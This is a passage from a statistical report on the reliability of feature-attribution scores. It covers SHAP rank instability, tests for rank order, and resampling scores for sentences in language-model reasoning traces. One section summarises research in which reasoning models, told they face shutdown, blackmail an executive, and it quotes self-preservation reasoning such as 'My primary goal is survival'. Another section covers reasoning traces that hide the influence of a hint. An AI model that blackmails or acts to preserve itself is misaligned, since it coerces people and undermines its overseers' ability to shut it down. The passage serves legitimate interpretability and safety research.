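Retraining the explained model can also reorder features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that the order of 23% of feature pairs was unstable across 50 models trained on the same data with different seeds, even with a fixed test set.

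### When two scores share draws

The calculation for "superb" and "acting" adds the two variances, which is correct only if the errors in the two scores are independent. In general,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if the two scores tend to be too high in the same runs and negative if one tends to be too high when the other is too low. It is zero if each word has its own separate draws. If the effects of the two words had a correlation of 0.5, the true gap would equal 1.96 standard errors with 61 draws instead of 111. With a correlation of −0.5, 160 draws would be needed.

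Scores for different features often depend on the same random samples. KernelSHAP estimates all its scores from the same sampled coalitions, and SHAP typically uses the same background rows for every feature. Shapley scores also add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output. If an estimator keeps this total fixed, overestimating one feature's score means underestimating others, so covariances tend to be negative and adding two scores' variances can understate the variance of their difference.

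An error shared by two scores can also cancel out when they are compared. If the analyst estimates the original review's probability from ten sampled answers, any error in that estimate shifts the scores of "superb" and "acting" by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same.

The simplest way to account for the covariance is to calculate the difference A − B within each run, then find the standard error of the mean difference. If the differences from ten complete runs have standard deviation s, that standard error is s/√10. The t interval from the previous section then applies directly to the mean difference.

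Comparing separate intervals for the two scores is less reliable than testing the difference between them. With 111 independent draws per word and estimates equal to the targets, the 95% intervals are 0.21 to 0.33 for "superb" and 0.16 to 0.24 for "acting". These overlap even though the difference is just statistically significant. The intervals would keep overlapping until about 210 draws per word.

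### Ranking by absolute value

Many tools rank features by the absolute value of their scores, because a strong negative effect matters as much as a strong positive one. This favours features with noisy scores. If a feature's true score is zero and the estimate has normally distributed errors, the estimate's average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard error.

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.5 probability of being positive. Replacing one word changes this to 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, so the word's target score is zero. Replacing a second word always gives 0.45, so its score is always 0.05. With 20 draws, the first word's absolute score averages 0.07, and it outranks the second word in 50% of runs. Ranking by signed scores would reduce this to 25%.

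Averaging the absolute scores of many such runs does not reduce the 0.07. The analyst should average the signed scores first and then take the absolute value, so that positive and negative errors can cancel.

The feature at the top of a ranking also tends to have an inflated score, whether or not the analyst takes absolute values. If ten words all had a target of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.045, the highest of the ten estimates would average 0.27. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) describes this "winner's curse" in methods that look for the features with the greatest impact. The analyst can avoid it by choosing the top feature with one set of draws and estimating its score with another.

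### How often SHAP changes its leading feature

Hwang and colleagues, whose loan applicant example opened this report, measured rank instability on four tabular datasets with five types of model. They explained each input five times, with a different seed each time, and compared all ten pairs of explanations. Each explanation used 100 background rows, a size common in SHAP's official tutorials. To separate the sources of variation, they also trained models with different seeds while holding the explanation settings fixed.

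The most striking result came from the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting serious payment delays. The table shows how often the top-ranked feature changed when the model stayed the same.

| Dataset | Run pairs with different leaders, random rows | Run pairs with different leaders, CTE rows | Inputs with any change of leader in five runs, random rows |
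|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.4% | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% | 7.3% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 32.0% | 67.7% |

CTE, a sampling method that picks 100 rows to resemble the whole dataset, helped on Give Me Some Credit but not on the two smaller datasets. Give Me Some Credit has ten features, so KernelSHAP's budget covered all 1,024 coalitions, and the changes between runs there should come from the background rows alone. With random sampling, increasing the number of background rows from 100 to 1,600 reduced the share of run pairs with different top three features from 49% to 19%.

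Changing the model seed generally caused more disagreement than changing the explanation seed on German Credit and Diabetes, which have fewer than 1,000 rows each. The reverse was true on Give Me Some Credit and a census income dataset, which have about 45,000 rows each. On Give Me Some Credit, the feature rankings for several types of model varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

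The distances between whole score vectors looked small in the same runs. Hwang and colleagues used the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. If two features score 0.050 and 0.048 in one run and swap scores in the next, the distance is only about 0.003, even though a different feature now ranks higher.

Two random baselines help judge whether the distance between two runs is large. For score vectors, the baseline is the typical distance between two random divisions of a total of 0.4 among the features (a Dirichlet model). For rankings, it is the average distance between two random variations on a common order (a Mallows model). The share of run pairs that exceeded the score baseline rounded to zero for every dataset and model at 100 rows, but up to 49% of pairs for the FT-Transformer exceeded the baseline for the top three features.

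Part of this contrast comes from the baselines. Under the baseline formula, the threshold for score vectors on Give Me Some Credit is about 0.125. The average distance between an explanation from 100 random rows and one from the full training data was 0.006 to 0.010, so almost no distance could exceed the threshold. The threshold for the top three is so low that replacing a single feature exceeds it. The 42.9% is easier to interpret because it is a plain count with no baseline.

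The loan applicant is also an extreme case. The classifier predicted a bad credit risk with probability 0.94, and the rank of credit amount varied from first to sixth over five runs. No feature ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs, whereas three features did for the median applicant in that dataset.

#### Stable backgrounds and conditional sampling

K-Means, another way to choose the background, summarizes the training data with 100 cluster centres. Its explanations hardly changed between runs, but they were often far from those calculated with the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data reference in 89% of runs with K-Means, compared with 6% for random rows and 16% for CTE. Compressing the background changes the quantity being estimated, so runs can agree closely with each other and still differ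 from the full-data reference.

The comparison is cleanest for trees. For the neural networks, some sampled and reference explanations came from separate computations that implied different model outputs, with a gap of up to 0.216 for the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit. Hwang and colleagues therefore caution against attributing the distances between those explanations to the background alone.

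Most of their replacements came from rows of data rather than a learned generator, so the percentages do not show how often rankings change with a language model or an image generator. The closest test used conditional sampling on the Diabetes dataset. A tree-based method learned how the features depend on each other from 313 patients. They then explained predictions for 79 other patients, using 1,000 samples per estimate, and compared the results with KernelSHAP on 100 random rows.

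| Model and replacement method | Run pairs with different leaders | Run pairs with the same top three |
|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer, conditional | 5.2% | 85.7% |
| FT-Transformer, random rows | 7.1% | 73.8% |
| Simpler neural network, conditional | 5.8% | 82.2% |
| Simpler neural network, random rows | 9.0% | 80.1% |

Conditional sampling gave somewhat more stable rankings, but it also used more samples, so the experiment cannot show that conditioning was the reason. The leading feature still changed in more than 5% of pairs.

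The study has other limits. Hwang and colleagues describe their baselines as pragmatic yardsticks that depend on chosen parameters. The ten pairs for each input come from the same five runs, so they are not independent. On German Credit, which has sixteen features, KernelSHAP also sampled coalitions, and Hwang and colleagues could not control that seed in the software, so the results there mix the effects of sampling coalitions and sampling counterfactual inputs.

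### Testing every pair of features

An analyst can test pairs of features to learn which parts of a particular ranking to trust, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features form 190 pairs. If all twenty had the same target and the analyst tested each pair at the 5% level, 9.5 pairs on average would appear to differ.

This is the problem of multiple testing. One remedy is to control the family-wise error rate, the probability of making even one false claim. Holm's procedure does this using each test's p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

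Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, turn such tests into intervals for ranks. They study how the ranking of features by global importance, which averages each feature's scores over many inputs, depends on the inputs sampled. In a model of bicycle rentals, 50 observations were too few to settle whether working day or month ranked higher. One ranking appeared in 69.4% of 1,000 samples and another in 29.1%.

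Their method tests every pair in both directions with a paired t-test, which uses the differences within each input and so accounts for the covariance. After correcting the p-values, it counts the significant results. With first place as rank 1, each feature's interval is

best possible rank = 1 + number of features significantly above it

worst possible rank = number of features − number significantly below it.

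With 95% confidence, all the intervals contain the true ranks at the same time. Suppose the tests show that "superb" and "acting" both outrank "The" and "is", but don't establish an order within either pair. The rank intervals are then 1 to 2 for "superb" and "acting", and 3 to 4 for "The" and "is". An analyst looking for the top feature can't rule out either "superb" or "acting".

The intervals remain valid even if the analyst looks at the ranking first and then reports only the most important features, but they can be wide. Neuhof and Benjamini calculate SHAP values exactly, so an analyst who uses a generator must still decide which variation the rows of scores represent. For one review, each row should be a complete run with new draws.

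### Verifying the top of the ranking

An analyst who cares only about the top few features does not need to test every pair. Goldwasser and Hooker apply a more powerful test to the scores from a single computation, using their estimated standard errors. To check the order, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Sort the features by their observed scores.
2. Compare the top feature with every feature below it and keep the largest p-value.
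3. If that p-value is at most α, the chosen error rate, accept the first rank.
4. Repeat the comparison for the second feature and those below it, then the third, and stop at the first failure.

The p-values account for the fact that the data determined which feature came first. In the simplest case, where the runner-up gives the largest p-value,

p = 2 × (1 − Φ(gap / standard error of the gap)),

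where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the observed gap between "superb" and "acting" is 0.07, p is 0.40 with 20 draws per word and 0.049 with 111.

To check which features belong in the top K, regardless of their order, the analyst fixes K in advance and compares each feature in the set with each feature outside it. The set is verified if every comparison confirms that the feature inside outranks the one outside.

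For either procedure, the probability of a false claim is at most α if the scores are independent, unbiased and normally distributed, with known variances. Neither procedure needs a further correction for the number of comparisons, because a rank counts as verified only if all its comparisons succeed. Adding features can make a rank harder to verify but not easier. For rankings by absolute value, Goldwasser and Hooker flip the sign of negative scores and still treat the results as normally distributed. This is a good approximation when the sign of a score is clear, but not when a noisy score is near zero.

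They tested the procedures on neural networks for five tabular datasets, with 30 inputs from each and 50 runs per input. The highest error rate for any input was 4% at α = 0.05 and 12% at α = 0.2. KernelSHAP also stayed within the limits, although its scores share coalitions and so violate the independence assumption. A run that verified nothing counted as error-free, so a low error rate doesn't show that the test is informative. On German Credit, the median number of verified ranks was one at α = 0.05 and two at α = 0.2. For more than a quarter of the inputs, the test could not confirm even the leading feature at α = 0.05. It still tended to verify more ranks than the method of Neuhof and Benjamini.

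#### Sampling until the order is clear

Goldwasser and Hooker offer two algorithms designed to take more draws after a failed test and test again without raising the error rate.

SPRT-SHAP uses a sequential probability ratio test, which remains valid however often the analyst checks. It compares how well the data fit the observed order with how well they fit a tie or the reverse order. With α = 0.1 and the paper's other settings, the ratio must reach 8. The test needs many samples. At this α and with up to 50,000 samples, the algorithm could not reliably verify the order of the top five features on any of the five datasets.

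StableSHAP begins with 100 samples per feature. When it cannot separate features i and j, it discards their samples and draws new ones. If both get the same number, that number is

n = (z / observed gap)² × (sᵢ² + sⱼ²),

where s is the standard deviation of single samples and z is 1.96 for α = 0.05. A gap of 0.07 in the running example gives 111 draws, for which the chance of success is about 50%. The suggested buffer of 10% raises that chance only to about 54%. The formula is also sensitive to errors in the observed gap. A pilot that happens to show a gap of 0.15 suggests 24 draws, and one that shows 0.02 suggests about 1,350.

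Discarding the old samples makes each new test independent of the previous ones, but errors can still accumulate. If two features are tied and the analyst runs five independent tests at α = 0.1, the probability of at least one false verification is 41%. StableSHAP limits the number of attempts by capping samples at 10,000 per feature. In the experiments, its highest error rate equaled α at both α = 0.1 and α = 0.2. These figures exclude inputs on which the algorithm failed to verify the ranking in more than 10% of runs, which are probably the inputs with the closest scores.

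In these experiments, replacements were also drawn from the data, with ten samples for each coalition. The method also works with a generator if each score has its own draws and its standard error includes all the sampling. It cannot correct bias in the generator, so the order is verified only for that generator.

### Testing a feature against its replacements

The tests so far compare features with each other. Burns and colleagues instead test whether a single feature has an unusual effect compared with replacements from a generator. Their null hypothesis, the assumption the test tries to reject, is that the model's output for the original input comes from the same distribution as its outputs when the generator replaces that feature.

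The simpler hypothesis that a feature has no effect is avoided because it is practically always false for a neural network. Almost any change to the input alters the output slightly, so with enough samples, a test of "no effect" would select every feature.

Their Interpretability Randomization Test draws K replacements and calculates

p = (1 + number of replacements with an output at least as high as the original) / (K + 1).

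All three replacements for "superb" give a probability below the original review's 0.92, so with 100 draws p is 1/101, or about 0.01. But the test uses only the order of the outputs. If the classifier returned 0.89 for the original review, "wonderful" would score higher at 0.90 and p would rise to about 0.60, while the mean effect would fall only from 0.27 to 0.24.

After testing every feature, Burns and colleagues control the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features for which the null hypothesis is true. A rate of 20% allows one false selection in five on average, which is less strict than limiting the chance of any error. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values and finds the largest i for which

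the i-th smallest p-value ≤ α × i/m.

It then selects the i features with the smallest p-values. This controls the rate if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a certain way, and a stricter version controls it under any dependence. The number of draws, K, limits what the procedure can find because the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1). Selecting a single feature out of 100 at α = 0.05 requires at least 1,999 draws for each feature.

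That many calls to a large generator may be too expensive. The One-Shot Feature Test draws one replacement per feature and calculates the difference d between the original output and the new one. If the null hypothesis is true, d is as likely to be negative as positive, so the large negative differences indicate how many large positive ones arose by chance. The test selects every feature with d ≥ c, where c is the smallest threshold that satisfies

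(1 + number of features with d ≤ −c) / (number of features with d ≥ c) ≤ α.

At α = 0.2, a threshold with ten large positive differences and one large negative difference is just acceptable, since (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2. Because of the added 1 in the numerator, the test selects either at least five features or none, so it is unsuitable for a single four-word review.

The formal guarantee requires the differences to be independent, which is rarely true for words in a sentence or patches of an image. Burns and colleagues prove a weaker limit of Nα for several independent inputs with up to N features each. With five patches per image and α = 0.2, that limit is 100%, which provides no guarantee.

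In simulations, the tests did better than this limit suggests. At α = 0.2, the false discovery rate exceeded the target in only one setting, where the one-shot test reached 21.2%. The one-sided randomization test found 98% of the important features with a neural network and independent features, but none with correlated features and a model that responds in jumps. The generator in these simulations sampled from exactly the distribution that the null hypothesis assumes.

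Burns and colleagues then applied the one-shot test to an image classifier, using a generator that fills in missing regions. The test selected 72 of 222 hand-drawn patches on 50 photographs. For film reviews, BERT generated the replacements, and the test selected about 4% of 95,518 words and word fragments, including "terrible", "pleased" and "disappointed". No one knows which selections are correct, so these results cannot confirm the false discovery rate.

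In one photograph, replacing an airship lowered the classifier's probability for "airship" from 0.970 to 0.052. Replacing a patch of empty sky lowered it to 0.811, and the test selected that patch too. The generator had filled the patch with something unrealistic, so the drop may reflect the flawed replacement more than the patch's importance. Burns and colleagues traced many of their counterintuitive selections to such replacements. The false discovery rate applies to differences from the generator's output, so it describes feature importance only as far as that output is realistic.

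### A detectable effect may be too small to matter

An analyst can also test whether a word's mean effect is zero by checking whether the interval for its score contains zero. With enough draws, this test detects effects too small to matter. A word with a mean effect of 0.001 and the same standard deviation as "superb" would reach 1.96 standard errors, and so be statistically significant at the 5% level, after about 386,000 draws, even though it would change the classifier's probability by only a tenth of a percentage point on average.

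With more draws, the randomization test's p-value instead converges to the probability that a replacement gives an output at least as high as the original. But this test too can select a trivial effect. If every replacement for a word lowered the output only from 0.92 to 0.919, p would be 0.01 with 100 draws, the same as for "superb".

A better approach is to decide before sampling how large an effect must be to matter, then compare the whole interval with that value. If the minimum is 0.05, the earlier interval for "superb" from 150 draws, 0.212 to 0.313, lies entirely above it, so the effect is large enough. An interval from 0.001 to 0.003 would indicate a real effect that is too small to matter. An interval from 0.01 to 0.09 would not settle whether the effect is large enough, because it includes values on both sides of the minimum.

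The same reasoning applies to gaps between features. With 1,000 draws per word and an estimated gap of 0.07, the 95% interval for the gap between "superb" and "acting" is 0.047 to 0.093. The interval excludes zero, so the order is clear. But if only gaps of at least 0.05 matter, this one may be smaller than that, because the interval extends slightly below 0.05. The analyst can call two features practically tied only if the interval lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05. A non-significant test is not enough, since with 20 draws per word, 87% of runs would give a non-significant result despite the gap of 0.07.

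## Scoring reasoning steps and concepts when the answer is also sampled

A language model that reasons before it answers can produce different reasoning and a different answer each time it runs on the same question. Suppose the feature being scored is one sentence of a model's reasoning about a maths problem. With the original sentence, the model answers correctly with probability 0.9. With a replacement, the probability is 0.4 for half of the possible sentences and 0.8 for the other half, which averages 0.6. The original sentence therefore raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.3. The variance between replacements is 0.04, and the variance of single answers within a replacement averages 0.20. The standard error of the estimated 0.6 is the square root of the nested formula, between/K + within/(KR), which can be used to compare different ways of dividing 100 answers among K replacements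 with R answers each.

| Replacement sentences (K) | Answers for each (R) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.077 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.205 |

Sampling one answer per replacement is natural for a chain of reasoning, because the model can write a new sentence and then continue to an answer. The analyst must also estimate the 0.9. If they do so using another 100 answers, the estimated effect of 0.3 has a standard error of 0.057.

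Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid sampling answers by working with the model's own probabilities. They take one response r to a prompt p and score each token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt by

A = log( Pr(r | p) / Pr(r | p with that token unknown) ).

The lower probability is a sum over every token that could fill the gap, weighted by the model's probability for that token there. This requires access to token probabilities, which are easy to get from a model that runs locally but not from a chatbot. The score also describes only one response. To score the final answer to a maths problem, the analyst would have to add up the probabilities of all the reasoning that could lead to it. This is impossible in practice, so analysts usually sample instead.

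### Resampling one sentence of a chain of reasoning

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, score each sentence in a reasoning trace, the text that a model writes before its answer. For a sentence S, the procedure is as follows:

1. Cut the trace just before S and let the model continue 100 times. Each continuation, called a rollout, starts with a replacement sentence T and runs to a final answer.
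2. Cut the trace just after S and collect another 100 rollouts.
3. Discard the rollouts from step 1 in which T means much the same as S.
4. Compare the two distributions of final answers.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for distributions P and Q over answers a is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × log( P(a) / Q(a) ).

It is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. In the invented case, with natural logarithms, replacing the sentence gives D = 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1) = 0.31. The order matters, since swapping P and Q gives 0.23. Bogdan and colleagues define two scores:

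resampling importance = D( answers after T ‖ answers after S )

counterfactual importance = D( answers after T, given that T differs from S ‖ answers after S ).

They applied this to the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B at temperature 0.6. From 1,000 problems in a mathematics benchmark, they chose ten that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences, so scoring an average trace takes more than 14,000 rollouts. They left out sentences that came after the model had settled on an answer (over 98% of rollouts agreed).

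Sentences that state a plan or express doubt about earlier steps had higher counterfactual importance than sentences that recall facts or calculate. Calculations had the largest effect under an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once. One trace shows why the two methods can disagree. The model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, and its reasoning was leading to the wrong answer, 20. Sentence 13 stated a plan to convert the number to decimal first, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at this sentence, but forced answers did not, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

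The main pattern also appeared in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Both tests used the same ten problems, chosen because the model's answers varied, so they provide little evidence about problems that a model nearly always gets right.

Bogdan and colleagues also measure a sentence's effect on a later sentence as the difference between the probabilities that the later sentence appears with and without the earlier one. In one trace, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. They list other effects as small as 0.06. If both probabilities are near one half and each comes from 100 rollouts, the standard error of their difference is 0.07, so an effect of 0.06 could easily be noise.

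### How filtering by meaning changes the score

Bogdan and colleagues decide whether two sentences differ in meaning by converting each into a vector with a small language model and calculating the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. They keep a replacement if its similarity to the original is below 0.8, the median for all pairs of original and replacement sentences in their data.

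The filter changes the quantity being estimated. Suppose in the invented case the model rephrases the original sentence in 80% of rollouts, and a rephrased sentence leaves the probability of a correct answer at 0.9. In the other 20%, that probability averages 0.6, as before.

| | All replacements | Only those that differ in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a correct answer | 0.84 | 0.60 |
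| Drop from 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| KL divergence | 0.017 | 0.31 |
| Expected usable rollouts out of 100 | 100 | 20 |

As with "hot" in "hot air balloons", we can either let the generator repeat the original or require something different. The KL divergence exaggerates the gap between the two scores because, for small differences, it grows roughly with the square of the difference. Here, filtering makes the drop five times as large but the divergence 18 times as large.

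Bogdan and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered score may overestimate the importance of sentences that the model tends to repeat. In this example it underestimates their importance, because rephrased sentences that lead to the same answers dilute the effect.

With 20 usable rollouts, the standard error of the estimated 0.60 is 0.11, more than twice what it would be with 100. The median threshold removes about half of the replacements across the dataset, but the share varies by type of sentence. Replacements often had a different meaning for plans and expressions of doubt, and less often for calculations. Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become unreliable when few replacements remain, for example fewer than ten. If the model rephrases a sentence 95% of the time, the analyst would need about 1,000 rollouts to get 50 usable ones.

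The analyst must also choose the threshold. A median threshold depends on the traces in the dataset, so adding traces can change which replacements count as different, and therefore change the scores of the old traces. Cosine similarity may also be very high between two calculations that differ in a single digit, even when that digit changes the answer. The analyst can fix the threshold in advance, read a sample of pairs above and below it, and report the number of usable rollouts for every sentence.

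### Why estimated KL divergence is too high

Estimated KL divergence has an upward bias, because random differences between two samples always count as a positive distance. If two sets of rollouts come from exactly the same distribution, their observed answer shares will still differ a little. For small differences, the divergence is approximately half the sum of (P(a) − Q(a))²/Q(a). For an answer with probability p, the expected squared difference between the observed shares is p(1 − p) × (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the two sample sizes. Dividing by p and adding up over k possible answers gives

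expected score with no effect ≈ (k − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m).

With four answers and 50 rollouts on each side, this is 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.06. That is about as large as the true divergence when the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.90 to 0.78, so a sentence with no effect can appear to matter.

| Rollouts after replacement | Rollouts with original sentence | Expected score with no effect |
|---|---|---|
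| 100 | 100 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.19 |

The table assumes four equally likely answers. The last figure comes from a direct calculation because the approximation gives only 0.17 for such a small sample. Averaging the scores of many sentences does not remove the bias, because every score is too high on average.

The bias is largest for sentences with few usable rollouts. In Bogdan and colleagues' data, these sentences were more often calculations than plans, so differences in sample size should have made calculations look more important than they are, and cannot explain why plans scored higher. The number of possible answers could still matter, because it tends to be larger early in a trace, before the model has ruled any out, and this inflates the scores of early sentences.

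#### Zero counts and smoothing

If an answer appears after replacement but never with the original sentence, Q(a) is zero and the divergence is infinite. This happens easily in maths problems, where a model can produce many different wrong answers. Suppose 50 rollouts with the original sentence give answer A 45 times and answer B five times, while 50 rollouts after replacement give A 30 times, B 15 times and a new answer, C, five times.

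The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small constant to every count before calculating the shares.

| Constant added to each count | Estimated divergence |
|---|---|
| 0 | infinite |
| 0.01 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.27 |

Answer C came up in only five of the 100 rollouts, yet the constant determines how much it contributes to the score. The analyst should choose the constant and the list of possible answers before looking at the scores, and use the same ones for every sentence. Merging rare answers into one "other" category can also help.

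#### A permutation baseline

The analyst can estimate the score that chance alone would produce by shuffling the answers between the two conditions. In the example, the analyst pools all 100 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 50 and calculates the divergence with the same smoothing. Repeating this 1,000 times gives a distribution of scores for a sentence with no effect. With a smoothing constant of 1, these scores average about 0.03, compared with the observed 0.27. The share of shuffled scores at least as large as the observed one gives a p-value.

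Subtracting the average shuffled score makes scores computed from different sample sizes easier to compare. Some corrected scores will be negative. The analyst should keep them, because replacing them with zero would bring back part of the bias. The correction is accurate when the sentence has no effect but only approximate when the effect is large.

Shuffling answers individually is valid when each rollout has its own replacement sentence. If several answers share a replacement, shuffling them individually makes the baseline too low, just as resampling them individually makes a bootstrap interval too narrow.

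A signed difference in the probability of one chosen answer avoids most of these problems. It has no upward bias, cannot become infinite and shows the direction of the effect. But it misses changes that leave that answer's probability the same, such as a shift in probability between two other answers.

### When the removed idea comes back

Replacing a sentence does not stop the model from expressing the same idea two sentences later. If it does, the final answer may hardly change, and an important idea can receive a low score. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, address this with a resilience score. They replace the sentence, look for the closest match in the new text, and resample again from that point if the match is close enough. The score is the number of times the idea survives before it stays away. They then define a stricter measure of importance, called counterfactual++:

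D( answers, given that no sentence from T onwards resembles S ‖ answers after S ).

They tested four reasoning models in a fictional scenario in which an AI system learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. For each model, they took 20 traces that led to blackmail and collected 100 rollouts per sentence. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

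Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, fewer than any other type. Their counterfactual++ importance was 0.001 to 0.003, while sentences that set out a plan scored higher. With the simpler measure, all sentence types looked about equally important. Macar and colleagues call the self-preservation result a null finding and do not treat it as proof that the motive is absent, because a model's internal processing may not match its text.

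With 100 rollouts on each side and two common outcomes, the plain KL estimate would average about 0.01 for a sentence with no effect. The reported values are below that, so either nearly all the rollouts had the same outcome or a different estimator was used. Either way, the values are not evidence of an effect, and the difference between 0.001 and 0.003 is too small to interpret.

The higher scores for plans are harder to interpret, because the stricter measure selects rollouts by what the model wrote after the replacement. Suppose 60 of 100 rollouts end in blackmail, and a certain plan appears in 54 of those 60 but in only four of the other 40. Among the 42 rollouts without the plan, six end in blackmail, or 14%. The rate seems to drop from 60% to 14% even if replacing the original sentence changed nothing, because rollouts heading for another outcome seldom contain the plan. Resampling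 wherever the idea returns, as the resilience procedure does, is better than discarding those rollouts. But the score still compares the original with traces selected for lacking the idea, and repeated resampling adds to the computation that Macar and colleagues already name as the main limitation.

#### Who writes the replacement

Macar and colleagues also compared sentences the model generated at a given point with handwritten sentences and sentences copied from other traces. All expressed ideas that might discourage blackmail, such as doubt or ethical concern. The model ignored 11% of its own sentences and 25% to 28% of the others, as judged from the text just before and after the insertion. The handwritten and copied sentences changed the blackmail rate little, while some of the model's own reduced it by up to 100%.

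On maths problems, by contrast, the model ignored 32% of its own sentences but only 9% of the handwritten ones. Scores from handwritten replacements therefore cannot replace scores from resampling, and the direction of the error may depend on the task.

#### Many small effects

An influence may be spread over so many sentences that none has a detectable effect alone. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of that answer by at least ten percentage points, and for each question chose a trace that never mentioned the hint. For each sentence in the trace, they copied the text up to that point into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 answers. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they copied more of the trace.

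If a rise of 30 percentage points were spread evenly over 60 sentences, each sentence would contribute half a point. With 100 rollouts on each side, the standard error of a single sentence's effect would be about seven points. The total effect would be easy to detect, but a ranking of the 60 sentences would mostly reflect noise.

One way to measure small effects is to pool similar sentences. Macar and colleagues did this for a model that decided whether to interview job applicants. For each of eight résumés and four versions of the applicant's name, they generated 500 traces and resampled once from every sentence. They grouped the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters and averaged the change in the "yes" rate. They used a signed difference instead of KL divergence because the outcome is yes or no.

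For one sentence, this difference can only be −1, 0 or 1. The answers were "yes" about 46% of the time, so the difference's standard deviation can be as high as 0.7. At that level, it takes about 20,000 sentences to reduce the standard error of a cluster's average to half a percentage point. Neighbouring sentences share a rollout, which counts as "after" for one and "before" for the next, so their errors tend to have opposite signs.

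The reported effects suggest how large the noise was. The phrase "Okay, let's see." has almost no content, yet it is among the most influential clusters for three résumés, with effects of −1.6, −1.2 and +2.0 percentage points. Effects of this size are therefore doubtful. A reminder that the question was only whether to interview the applicant raised the "yes" rate for all eight résumés, by up to 7.5 points. This consistency is better evidence than the size of any single effect, since the most extreme of 32 noisy averages tend to be exaggerated.

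### Averaging over several rewritten texts

Some explanations score a concept instead of a word or sentence, for example the quality of service in a restaurant review or an applicant's gender. To change a concept, an analyst can ask a language model to rewrite the text, and there are many ways to do so. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, average over K rewritten texts:

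effect = (1/K) × Σ ( f(x′ₖ) − f(x) ).

They tested this on restaurant reviews for which people had written edited versions, such as the same review with bad service instead of good. They explained five classifiers that assign probabilities to ratings of one to five stars. For each of 24 concept changes, they compared the estimated effect with the effect of the human edit. Each error reported below is the average of three distance measures.

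| Source of the rewritten texts | Error with one text | Error with ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |

Averaging helped in every case, but the errors fell by only 7% to 14%. If they had come entirely from random differences between the rewritten texts, averaging ten would have cut them by about two-thirds, so most of the error must have another source. The models may rewrite reviews in a systematically different way from people, which would be a form of generator bias. The human edits used as the reference also add error, because each is only one of many possible edits, and averaging more of the model's texts does not reduce that error.

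Gat and colleagues also tried matching, which looks for existing reviews that resemble the original but differ in the concept. Ten matches again worked better than one, but beyond a certain number the errors grew because each additional match resembled the original less. Independent rewrites from a language model do not have this problem because they all come from the same distribution.

### Sharing information between questions

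When the explained model samples its answers, each rewritten text needs many responses, which can be expensive. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, reduce this cost with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the effects for all questions together. They define the effect of a concept C on the answers to a question x as

effect = average over alternative values c′ of D( answers to x with C changed to c′ ‖ answers to x ).

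This definition averages the divergences, whereas Bogdan and colleagues pool the answers first and calculate one divergence. In the invented maths case, averaging the divergences for the two kinds of replacement gives 0.40, while pooling gives 0.31. The results differ because KL divergence is convex, so Jensen's inequality applies here as it did to log-odds.

Matton and colleagues note that plain estimates of this effect vary a lot when there are few responses. Their model therefore assumes that concepts in the same category, such as social identity, have effects of similar magnitude, although the direction may differ between questions. In a simplified version, effects on the log-odds in one category are centred on zero with a standard deviation τ. An effect measured as b with standard error s then becomes

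adjusted effect = b × τ² / (τ² + s²).

If b is 1.0 and s is 0.5, the adjusted effect is 0.8 in a category where effects are usually large (τ = 1) and 0.14 in one where they are usually small (τ = 0.2). The data from all questions determine τ. The adjustment makes the estimates less noisy, but it can hide a question with an unusually large effect in a category where most effects are small.

Matton and colleagues used the effects to check whether language models explain their answers faithfully. They had GPT-4o rewrite the questions, collected 50 responses to each version, and counted how often the explanations mentioned each concept. They defined faithfulness as the correlation between a concept's effect and how often it is mentioned. The table shows the results, with 90% credible intervals, for 30 questions from a social-bias test and 30 from medical licensing exams.

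| Explained model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
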